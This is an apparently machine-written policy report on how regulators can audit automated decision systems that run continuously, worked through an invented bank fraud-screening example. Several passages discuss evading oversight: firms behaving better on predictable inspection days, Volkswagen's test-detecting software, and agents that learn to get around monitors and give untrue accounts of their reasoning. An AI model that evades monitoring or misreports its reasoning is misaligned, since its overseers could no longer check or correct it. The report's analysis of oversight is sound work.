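# How regulators can assess automated decision systems that run continuously

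## Continuous decision systems and the usual ways of checking compliance

A continuously operating decision system is an automated system that makes or carries out decisions in an unbroken stream, with no natural point for anyone to review each one. Banks use such systems to screen payments for fraud, investment firms to place trades, social media companies to rank posts, and delivery platforms to assign jobs. Some of these systems use no artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts both systems that follow predefined rules and systems that use machine learning as automated decision-making.

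Regulators have to judge whether these systems comply with the law, but most of their methods suit things that do not change, such as a product on a test bench or a letter of refusal.

### One decision and a stream of them

When a caseworker refuses someone a benefit, there is an applicant, a file, a date, a stated reason and a person who signed the letter. A reviewer checking whether the refusal was lawful can read the file, question the caseworker and, if necessary, replace the decision, after which the matter closes.

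An agency might replace the caseworker with a formula, or a trained model, that takes in each applicant's details and returns "grant" or "refuse". People still make a decision when they choose the formula and set its cut-off, and every later refusal follows from that choice. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) write such a policy as a function *f*: X → A, where X is the set of facts the system may receive about a case (a borrower's financial history, say) and A is the set of decisions open to it (lend or decline). A review of the caseworker's refusal concerns one output, *f*(x), for one applicant x, whereas a review of the stream of automated decisions concerns *f* itself and whatever mix of cases arrives.

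Gillis and colleagues see an opportunity for regulators to inspect and test a trained model before it is used on any applicant. An official's discretion cannot be examined this way because nobody can write it down in full before the official starts work. This advantage holds when the firm settles on a policy during training and then applies it, as in their framework, but many of the systems covered here change after release.

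The streams also differ considerably. A payment-screening system either releases or holds each payment. A trading algorithm responds to prices that other algorithms have just moved, so it is partly reacting to their decisions. Content ranking barely has separate decisions, since the system reorders the feed whenever someone opens the app. A gig-work platform may offer a driver dozens of jobs a week, set the pay for each and adjust the driver's score, and few of those decisions would be worth appealing on their own.

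The newest case is AI agents, which are programs, usually running on a language model, that receive a goal from a user and then choose and carry out the steps towards it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. An agent can call on software tools, recruit other agents and make payments, so the decisions in the stream may vary in kind as well as in number.

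Public bodies also run such systems. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, points to Los Angeles and New York, where software adjusts traffic signals as conditions change. He writes that these systems "do not wait for episodic human approval." People remain involved, but in a different role, because nobody can approve every signal change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a human *in* the loop approves each decision, as the caseworker did; a human *on* the loop watches and steps in on exceptions; and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

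### The firms involved, and what they are running

Two firms often share responsibility for one system. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the *provider* is the firm that develops and supplies the system, and the *deployer* is the firm that uses it under its own authority. (Readers who turn to Reed and colleagues will find the words arranged differently: their "user" is the Act's deployer, and their "deployer" is a firm in between that adapts a model for a particular use.)

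The split matters because the deployer is responsible for a system it may not understand well. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from a survey of UK finance that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for in-house systems. Where firms lack that knowledge, they rely on contracts and the vendor's assurances.

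A deployer's *configuration* is everything that determines how the system behaves at a given time, including the model version, instructions, tools, memory, data sources and thresholds. A bank that starts holding payments at a fraud score of 80 instead of 90 has changed its configuration, even though the model is the same.

*Drift* is change in a system's behaviour or error rate over time, whether the system changed or its surroundings did. Fraudsters may invent a trick that is new to the model, for example, and errors then rise even though the configuration has not changed. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a system that passes its tests today and fails them tomorrow because the provider quietly updated the underlying model. Agents can also drift without an update, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) uses the phrase "runtime behavioural drift" for an agent whose behaviour shifts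 through its accumulated interactions.

### A payment-screening system

This report uses one invented example throughout. A bank screens outgoing payments for fraud with a system it buys from an outside provider. The system handles 50,000 payments a day, or one every 1.7 seconds on average. It holds 2,000 of them (4%) and releases the other 48,000.

The system decides 1% of all payments wrongly, or 500 a day. A wrong decision may be a hold on a legitimate payment or the release of a fraudulent one. The system's *tolerated failure rate* is the highest share of wrong decisions at which it may keep running as approved. Here that rate is 2%, or 1,000 wrong decisions a day, so the system is running at half its limit.

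Both percentages are shares of all payments. If all 500 daily errors were wrongful holds, a quarter of the bank's 2,000 daily holds would be mistakes, but the overall error rate would still be 1%. Over a year, the system makes 18.25 million decisions and gets 182,500 of them wrong without exceeding the tolerance.

### How much autonomy firms allow

The best recent figures on autonomy come from UK finance. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents, of which 80% already used agents and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year.

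Most of those agents have limited autonomy. The same 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions. About 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. These shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

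Large trading houses are similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a November 2026 Financial Times story that the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026) relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*.

The survey asked about agents, so the 2% does not measure the share of firms whose systems decide without a person. Conventional fraud filters and trading algorithms, which have run without case-by-case approval for years, may not appear in the answers. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules, the 46% category, may well be a continuously operating decision system too, since a rule written once can be applied to payments for months. The sample is also small (2% of 105 firms is about two), and the firms reported on themselves.

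Other surveys give very different numbers. This seems to be mostly because "autonomy" can mean different things. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms had agents and said that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That figure is compatible with the Bank's if the Alliance counted any power to act as autonomy.

Outside finance, the freedom firms give AI agents varies by industry. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm in its data, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restrict agents to looking things up. Software teams go further. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) covers organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents either let some changes to live software through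 on automated checks alone or were working towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month probably partly reflects who happened to answer, so the trend deserves less weight than the level.

UK regulators expect AI systems to act with more autonomy. The FCA's Mills Review of June 2026, summarised by CIO Dive, describes AI moving "from recommending to acting", with risks spreading from single firms to the whole system. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports a November warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that automated decisions could amplify market swings if many agents respond to similar information. The same month, the FCA set out its expectations for firms and technology suppliers in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

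### Four ways of checking compliance

Regulators have four usual tools for checking an automated system, which differ mainly in when someone examines the system. Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage that a rule governs from the stage at which anyone checks compliance with it. For instance, a rule about how a lender may build its credit model governs the period before release, but a regulator might not check whether the lender followed it until complaints arrive two years later.

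*Approval before use* means examining a system before it makes its first live decision. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, this examination is the conformity assessment. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes the assessment as taking place before the system goes on the market, with a CE marking then affirming the result. Depending on the route, either the provider or a third party carries it out. Many systems are not yet subject to these duties, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

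There is a good case for testing a model before its release, when it has not yet harmed anyone. Early testing also avoids the risk of punishing bad luck, which arises when a regulator judges only by results. A lender's loans may go bad because of a recession rather than an overly risky lending model.

In a *periodic audit*, an auditor reviews records, controls and perhaps a sample of past decisions once a year or once a quarter. For the payment-screening system, an annual audit might draw on any of 18.25 million decisions but would examine only a tiny fraction of them. Many firms do less than this. DIGIT notes that in the Bank and FCA survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported periodic system reviews, and a similar share reported ongoing monitoring.

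*Reassessment after a declared change* begins whenever the provider or deployer reports that it has altered the system enough to put the earlier approval in doubt, so it has no fixed date. The AI Act calls such an alteration a "substantial modification". One would expect the bank's provider to declare that it had replaced the fraud model outright, but if it adjusted the model slightly every week, someone would have to decide whether the adjustments ever added up to a change worth declaring.

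*Individual rights to explanation or review* start with a person and a decision that has already affected them. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which provides for human intervention as a safeguard against purely automated decisions. A customer whose rent payment the bank has held can ask why, and can ask for a member of staff to review the decision. The review covers only that payment and happens only if the customer asks for it.

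All four are forms of *episodic compliance*, in which someone checks the system at particular moments, such as before release, once a year, after a declared change or after a complaint. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the assumption behind this approach, which is that a product has stable characteristics that an assessor can certify at a defined point and review from time to time. A system that keeps making decisions and changing between checks does not fit this assumption well.

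Regulators need not test everything all the time. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes between calendar-based review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenge (deliberate attempts to make the system fail, at planned intervals) and reassessment after particular events. Calendar-based review and event-triggered reassessment closely resemble tools regulators already have. Only continuous monitoring covers the time between these checks.

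### What an assessor needs to find out

An assessor who can't inspect every decision has to inspect the arrangements that produce them. This means establishing who holds decision authority over the system, what constraints it runs under, and what capacity there is to override it.

*Decision authority* is the power to set the system's goals and thresholds, change it, give it access, reverse its decisions or stop it. In the example, the bank's head of fraud may have chosen the fraud score at which the bank holds a payment, or an engineer at the provider may have set a default that nobody at the bank ever revisited. The assessor is looking for *effective authority*, which a person or firm can use in practice, and an organisation chart is weak evidence of that.

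A *constraint* is a limit on what the system may do, how much or how fast it may do it, or what it may do without asking a person. For example, the bank might forbid the system to hold more than 300 payments in an hour, or to hold any payment for longer than a day without a staff member's agreement.

*Override* means reversing one decision, changing the system's behaviour while it runs, or stopping it. Releasing a customer's rent payment and shutting down the whole screen are both overrides, but they require different people, different permissions and very different amounts of time. If an order to stop takes an hour to carry out, the system will on average decide another 2,083 payments first, about 21 of them wrongly.

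## What scheduled checks miss and what they do well

Scheduled checks give good evidence about a system if someone can identify a decision that matters, the system stays the same until the next check, the inspected period resembles the rest of the year, and the checks take place at all. Each of these conditions is harder to meet when a decision system runs continuously. Some of the resulting failures come from having a schedule. Others happen because the schedule is too predictable or nobody enforces it, and a regulator can fix those while keeping the schedule.

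### Decisions too small to count

A person's right to explanation or review has to attach to a particular decision. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, by Kalev and Vranjanin, emphasises that most automated processing falls outside this wording. The right applies only if there is a decision, no human is involved in it, and its effect is large enough.

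The point at which a decision is made is not always obvious. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely a person is to meet future payments and passes the score to lenders. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether producing the score counts as an automated decision, even though it is the lender that rejects the applicant. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that it does, provided that the lender "draws strongly" (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons) on the score when it enters, carries out or ends a contract.

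Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, describes two of the Court's arguments. On the facts from Wiesbaden, the score in practice decided the outcome, because a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that if the score fell outside Article 22, people would lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

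The same reasoning could apply to the provider in the payment-screening example. If the bank holds every payment with a fraud score above 80 and nobody reviews the payment first, the provider's score is arguably the decision, even though the provider never handles the customer's money.

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since moved UK law away from the EU's text by replacing Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The law went from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a general permission with safeguards, although tighter limits remain for especially sensitive data such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the new arrangement "a right of challenge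 with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Firms must still put the safeguards in place without being asked, but more now depends on whether the affected person objects.

The new Articles define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), draft guidance on which the ICO took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026), says that involvement is meaningful only if a person reviews every decision before it takes effect and can change the outcome. Designing the system or occasionally spot-checking it does not count. If the bank's staff reviewed 100 of the 2,000 daily holds before they took effect, the other 1,900 would still be solely automated.

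The draft also excludes the mechanical application of a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's refusal of certain types of payment card. Kalev and Vranjanin, who call this automated decision-*execution*, had argued for excluding it, though they acknowledge that Saxony's data protection commissioner took a different view of software that filtered job applicants by preset criteria. In payment screening, a rule that holds every first payment above £10,000 to a new recipient executes the bank's own decision, but a hold based on a fraud score is the system's decision because it evaluates the customer's behaviour. Two customers whose payments the bank holds may therefore have different rights, and neither is likely to know which kind of hold it was.

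Whether an effect is significant depends on context. In the ICO's examples, freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud or using an algorithm to set a factory worker's pay for each shift can have a significant effect, while recommending a video usually doesn't.

The remaining harms are those that build up over time. Suppose a delivery platform's ranking starts giving a driver slightly worse jobs, and he loses 20p on each of 40 jobs a week. No single 20p loss would count as a significant effect, but over a year he loses £416. The factory example suggests that the ICO would take an explicit pay cut seriously. A change in the order of job offers is harder to catch, because the driver never sees the jobs that went to other people.

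None of the ICO's criteria for significance involves adding decisions together. Its closest example is an online game that profiles children as they play and gives them personalised rewards to keep them playing. The ICO considers the manipulation as a whole likely to qualify as significant, even though it would be difficult to identify a single reward that caused the harm. A regulator could build on that example and treat a series of decisions as having one combined effect, but it would have to decide how many decisions to combine and over what period.

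The draft sensibly advises a firm that cannot reliably tell which people it seriously affects to apply the safeguards to all its decisions. The bank would then offer a review of every fraud-score hold. This would do less for a customer whose money the system wrongly released to a fraudster, because the payment has gone by the time she knows there is something to challenge.

Individual reviews also fail to reveal patterns across people. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. One applicant's file could show that the system had marked her, but not that it marked people like her more often than others. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO recognises that automated errors can spread quickly to large numbers of people, and expects firms to address such risks in an impact assessment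 when the overall risk is high. That is the right place to address them, but firms also write impact assessments at a particular moment.

### Systems that change between checks

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper test the assumption of a stable system by comparing how four sets of rules handle powerful AI models that developers use inside their own companies. These models are a demanding case because a developer's own staff may not want the stable versions that customers do. A company can retrain an internal model on its own data every day, connect it to new tools, or split it into several variants without ever producing a "release" that would prompt a check.

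The four sets of rules are the EU AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The table shows their timing as Kwon and Casper describe it.

| Rules | What happens on set dates | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Reassessment follows changes, not dates | The provider updates its report when capabilities change materially, for example through new tools |
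| SB 53 (California) | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; yearly self-review of the developer's safety framework | The developer sets its own criteria for which model changes need disclosure |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same quarterly summaries and yearly self-review | The same self-set criteria |
| Federal bill | Yearly updates to Congress | The main duties centre on release outside the company |

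Under the EU's rules, a provider reassesses a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its earlier safety case, but the provider itself makes that judgment. The American state laws also set a date that doesn't depend on the developer's judgment, but the developer then sends a summary without the underlying test data, so the regulator cannot check the conclusions. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March the system may be substantially different, even though the company judged each adjustment too small to report.

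The payment-screening system could deteriorate in the same way. Suppose the provider adjusts the model once a week, and each adjustment raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. Each adjustment then adds 50 wrong decisions a day out of 50,000, which is easy to defend as immaterial. After ten weeks the error rate has risen from 1% to the tolerated 2%, and after thirteen, when a quarterly report would be due, it is 2.3%. The harm depends on how long the bank takes to notice.

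Incident reports arrive faster than quarterly summaries. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours under RAISE and within 15 days under SB 53. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But these deadlines start only once something has gone wrong, and a slow rise in the error rate may never produce an event recognized as an incident.

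Kwon and Casper analysed legal texts as of January 2026 and did not measure how often internal systems change or how developers report in practice. The EU amendment of July 2026 postponed duties on high-risk systems, which are separate from the general-purpose model duties they compared. New York had enacted its law only weeks before the comparison, and the federal measure was still a bill, so anyone relying on the American intervals should check the current text.

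### Better behaviour on inspection days

An inspector who sees one week out of 52 has to assume that the other 51 were similar. This assumption is hard to test because usually nobody has measured what happened while the inspector was away. Air pollution in the United States is a rare exception.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the fine particles that get into people's lungs, and penalises counties that exceed the limits. Daily measurement is expensive, so many monitoring sites measure only every sixth day, on dates that the EPA publishes a year in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, realised that a NASA satellite had been passing over the same places every day, recording how much the particles in the air dimmed the sunlight in each 10-by-10-kilometre square.

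Zou used 13 years of these readings, from 2001 to 2013, for 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties. The main calculation is simple:

aerosol = β × off-day + controls + error

"Aerosol" is the logarithm of the satellite reading for a site and day, and "off-day" is 1 if the monitoring schedule skips that day and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is approximately the percentage by which pollution is higher on off-days. A six-day cycle falls on different days of the week, so it is hard to think of anything other than the monitoring schedule that would make every sixth day cleaner.

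Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, with or without controls for weather, season and location. That is about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The monitoring was least representative in the counties where it mattered most. The gap was over 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the EPA's annual standard, while counties far below the standard showed no gap.

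Further tests make other explanations for the gap less likely. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or at more than 800 sites that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap disappeared after monitoring ended. The satellite passes at about 10:30 in the morning and measures the whole column of air rather than the air at street level, but these limitations apply equally to monitored and unmonitored days.

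None of this required anyone to falsify a reading. Local governments issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. A bank could innocently do something similar. If it knows that the auditor will sample the first week of March, it might put extra staff on held payments that week, and the auditor would then measure a better system than customers normally deal with.

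Software makes deliberate evasion easier. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Zou cites the scandal as an example of what can happen when polluters can anticipate the regulator. The percentages from the air-quality study do not apply to such cases. The gap between behaviour during and outside checks could be far larger, because a firm can change its system's configuration in seconds, while a county has only loose control over its air.

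More frequent checks seem to help a great deal. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou warns that these sites are still open to gaming, particularly where no daily monitor is nearby. Even so, much of the problem came from the long interval between checks and the published calendar, and a regulator can change both without monitoring continuously.

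### Checks that nobody makes

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, which is less than 5% of employers in either case.

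These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and the law gives employers much discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the tool's score and the interview equal weight could reasonably decide that no audit is required. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law, which is arguably worse for a transparency rule than a high rate of proven violations.

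The city agency in charge did not resolve the uncertainty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the agency's first two years of enforcement. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The agency otherwise relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

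Violations of individual rights can also go unnoticed. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 UK employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The ICO's main concern was that these employers did not realise it. An employer who believes that a person makes the decisions will not offer applicants a way to challenge automated decisions.

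A daily monitoring feed would not have solved New York's problem either. The agency found one fault where another reader found seventeen, so it needed better reviewers more than extra data.

### What a fixed date is good for

Despite the strong evidence against them, scheduled checks have benefits that are easy to overlook, and the first is independence. The firm that runs a system usually also monitors it and decides what counts as an error. It may have reasons not to look too hard. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. An outside auditor with a legal right to visit can look for problems whether or not the firm does.

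Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US air pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found 14 metropolitan areas with suspicious clusters. Continuous measurement is of little use if the people it might embarrass can switch it off. In New York, an ordinary retrospective audit by someone outside the city government exposed the state of enforcement.

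Fixed dates also give both sides legal certainty. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to conform if its developer follows official EU standards, once these exist. If approval could lapse at any moment because a live indicator changed, the bank would not know whether it had lawfully screened this morning's payments. With fixed dates, there is also no need to argue about whether a change is material. A Californian developer who is convinced that nothing important has changed must still send the state a summary at the end of the quarter.

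In their criticism of the AI Act, Reed and colleagues describe a drawback of this certainty. A regulator can confirm that a firm ran a test and filed the paperwork without judging whether either made the system safer, and the firm may come to treat the certificate as the goal.

Scheduled checks also leave a dated record. If a customer claims that the screening system got worse in June, investigators need to know how it performed in March, and with which model version and threshold. A live dashboard is poor evidence of this unless someone has saved its past states and the configuration behind them. An audit report that records the configuration gives investigators and courts an earlier result to compare against.

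An audit also has a limited cost, and a good one needs less data than people tend to think. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 payments at random from the year's 18.25 million and determines whether the system decided each one correctly. If the true error rate is 1%, the auditor should find about ten errors, and the estimated rate will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. That is enough to conclude that the average error rate for the year is below 2%, even though the auditor has looked at only one payment in 18,250.

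A yearly average can hide a bad month. If the error rate was 1% for eleven months and 5% in December, the yearly figure comes to about 1.3%. The auditor would correctly report that the system had stayed within its limit over the year, even though customers faced five times the usual error rate in December. A larger sample would only make the 1.3% more precise. To find the bad month, the auditor has to break the sample down by date, which requires sampling more payments, or somebody has to measure the error rate during December.

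The saving from infrequent checks may also be smaller than it appears. According to EPA figures from 1993 cited by Zou, a monitoring site cost $21,000 a year if it took measurements every sixth day and $41,000 if it took them daily, so six times the data cost about twice as much. Automated decision systems can log every decision cheaply, but finding out which decisions were wrong is expensive because a person may have to phone the customer, and that work does grow with the number of payments checked.

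### Replace the schedule or add to it?

Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing risk once firms use autonomous AI, and that oversight must become "real-time rather than retrospective". Their argument mainly concerns AI agents, whose responses are hard to predict and may not recur when someone recreates the situation. An agent can also give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not be true. An investigator may therefore establish that an agent broke a rule without learning why, or whether it or a similar agent is likely to do so again.

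They want human reviewers to have live access to logs, test results and documentation instead of reviewing decisions after the event, with clear routes for escalating problems and possibly the authority to suspend the system. They think only automation could do this at the necessary scale, and note that the FCA's Mills Review recommended that the regulator develop its own AI-based supervisory model.

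The case against relying on retrospective checks alone is convincing. An audit in December cannot stop a payment made in June, and an agent that can move money may do serious damage within minutes.

The argument is much weaker as a case for abolishing scheduled checks. Much of it concerns explaining decisions, which an auditor often doesn't need to do. An auditor can establish that a system got 1% of payments wrong by comparing its decisions with what turned out to be true. Knowing why each error happened would help the bank fix the system, but the auditor can show that the system exceeded its limit without knowing this. The argument also applies less to conventional systems than to agents. A typical fraud model gives the same payment the same score every time, so an investigator with the saved version and the original data can rerun a disputed decision months later.

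The difficulties Reed and colleagues identify also affect live oversight. They acknowledge that training may encourage agents to find ways around monitoring and guardrails, and that correcting an autonomous system's behaviour is still largely a research topic. If agents can evade a monitor that is itself an AI system, somebody has to test the monitor from outside, much as an auditor would.

The proposal is also untested. It rests on a legal analysis of UK and EU rules, not on a trial in which live supervision caught failures that audits had missed. Microsoft helped to fund the analysis. The paper's conclusions are milder than its abstract. Reed and colleagues still consider regulatory outcomes, guidance and risk governance appropriate tools for autonomous AI.

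Regulators should add continuous monitoring and change what they use scheduled checks for. A yearly audit is a poor way to discover that a payment screen went wrong in December, but a good way to discover that the bank's monitoring was off for part of that month, or that the monitoring counted a wrongful hold as correct whenever the customer didn't complain. To find such problems, the auditor should choose the dates without telling the bank and draw payments from the whole year, including days when the monitoring recorded nothing unusual.

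## Defining the system under assessment and the changes that reopen it

An auditor comparing the payment screen in December with its March version has to know what counted as "the payment screen" in March and whether any change since then should have led to a new assessment. Both points should be settled at approval. Otherwise the firm that runs the system will settle them later, when it has a reason to prefer one answer.

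### What belongs to the system

A fraud model only produces a score. Whether a customer's rent arrives on time also depends on the data used to calculate the score, the threshold the bank applies to it, and how the bank's other software handles a held payment. The assessor can start by making three lists.

| List | In the payment screen | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, holding threshold, the bank's own fixed rules, instructions and tools of any AI agent that sorts alerts | The bank lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 |
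| Systems that feed it | Customer records, device and location data, lists of accounts reported for fraud | A supplier changes how it codes the recipient's country |
| Systems that act on its output | Software that holds or releases the money, messages to customers, the staff review queue | The bank starts freezing accounts after two holds |

For an AI agent, the first list is longer. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, divides an agent's configuration into the model, prompts and policies, persistent memory, tools, the logic that coordinates the agent's steps, and its governance constraints. Any of these can change while the model stays the same. *AI Agents Under EU Law* puts more weight on what happens outside the agent, and treats an inventory of its external actions, data, connected systems and affected people as the provider's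 basic compliance task. Two agents with identical internals may need very different assessments if one drafts refund emails and the other pays the refunds.

The assessor can decide whether a component belongs on a list by asking whether changing it alone could alter which payments the bank holds or what a hold does to the customer. The list of reported accounts clearly belongs, but the bank's payroll software doesn't.

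If the system's boundary is too narrow, the assessor misses the causes of change. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, imagine an AI system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a suspected stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. The hospitals upgrade the firmware on their CT scanners, the incoming data shift, and the provider retrains the model to compensate. An assessor who drew the boundary around the model would notice nothing until the retraining, although the model had been receiving different images for some time.

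A change to one stage of a software pipeline can also alter the results of later stages that haven't changed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one stage extracts facts from CVs, another encodes them as numbers, and later stages score and shortlist the applicants. If a new version of the first stage started reading part-time work as a gap in employment, the ranking would change even though the scoring method had stayed the same.

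Punzi and colleagues, who include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, also point out that a firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's language model is responsible for the finished system, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance. When that information is missing, the assessor should keep the model inside the boundary and record it as unverified, because leaving it out would make the file look more complete than it is.

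EU guidance may come to favour drawing the system boundary around connected actions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That should make it harder to split one regulated system into several parts that look harmless, but the assessor still has to test separately whether compliant parts cause harm in combination.

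A boundary can also be too wide. If it includes all of the bank's IT, something inside it changes every day and no manager can answer for all of it.

A wide boundary can hide errors. Suppose the bank also counts 50,000 daily transfers between customers' own accounts as decisions of the screen, and the screen correctly releases every one. The same 500 errors are now divided by 100,000 decisions, so the error rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, although no customer is better off. A 2% tolerance would then allow 2,000 errors a day instead of 1,000. The assessor therefore has to specify which decisions count, as well as which components.

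A sensible boundary for the payment screen would put the configuration and the actions that follow a hold fully under assessment, and treat the feeds as monitored inputs. The bank would record which version of each feed it used and check incoming data for sudden changes, without anyone auditing the supplier's whole business.

Providers often sell one system to many customers, and an assessor may want to use evidence about one copy to assess another. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act has no test for when two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same. In one of the paper's cases, a provider has licensed a hospital triage system to twelve institutions. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, while one hospital's engineers make their own changes without the provider's oversight. The provider insists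 it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree.

Ferrario proposes comparing systems by their purpose, the requirements they must meet, and how well they currently meet them. A good result for a payment screen at one bank is therefore weak evidence about the screen at a second bank with a different threshold or different customers, though an incident at the first is still a reason to check the second.

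### Reassessing after any change

The simplest rule is to require a new assessment after any change to the configuration. *Conformance as a Distribution* proposes this rule to make the AI Act's term "substantial modification" precise. The firm computes a digest, a short code derived from the whole configuration, which changes if anyone alters even one character.

The great advantage is that nobody has to judge whether a change matters. The bank cannot describe a lower threshold as routine tuning, and an inspector can check within seconds whether the running system is the approved one. The records can also be made hard to tamper with. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) linked each record of a change to the previous one, so that a deleted or reordered entry would show. All 540 logs from the study's simulations, containing 43,814 records in total, passed a check of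 these links.

But the rule is unworkable for many continuous systems if applied literally. An agent that saves a note to its memory after every task would need a new assessment after every task. A firm would probably respond by updating less often, which is dangerous in fraud screening because fraudsters keep changing their methods. The firm might also start approving changes without reading them.

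The rule also does not cover changes that the firm cannot see. If the provider alters a model hosted on its own servers, the bank's files stay the same and so does the digest. Akhtyamov lists this among the problems that the design does not solve. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet model update, it occasionally ignores this instruction. No error message appears, and nobody identifies the pattern for weeks.

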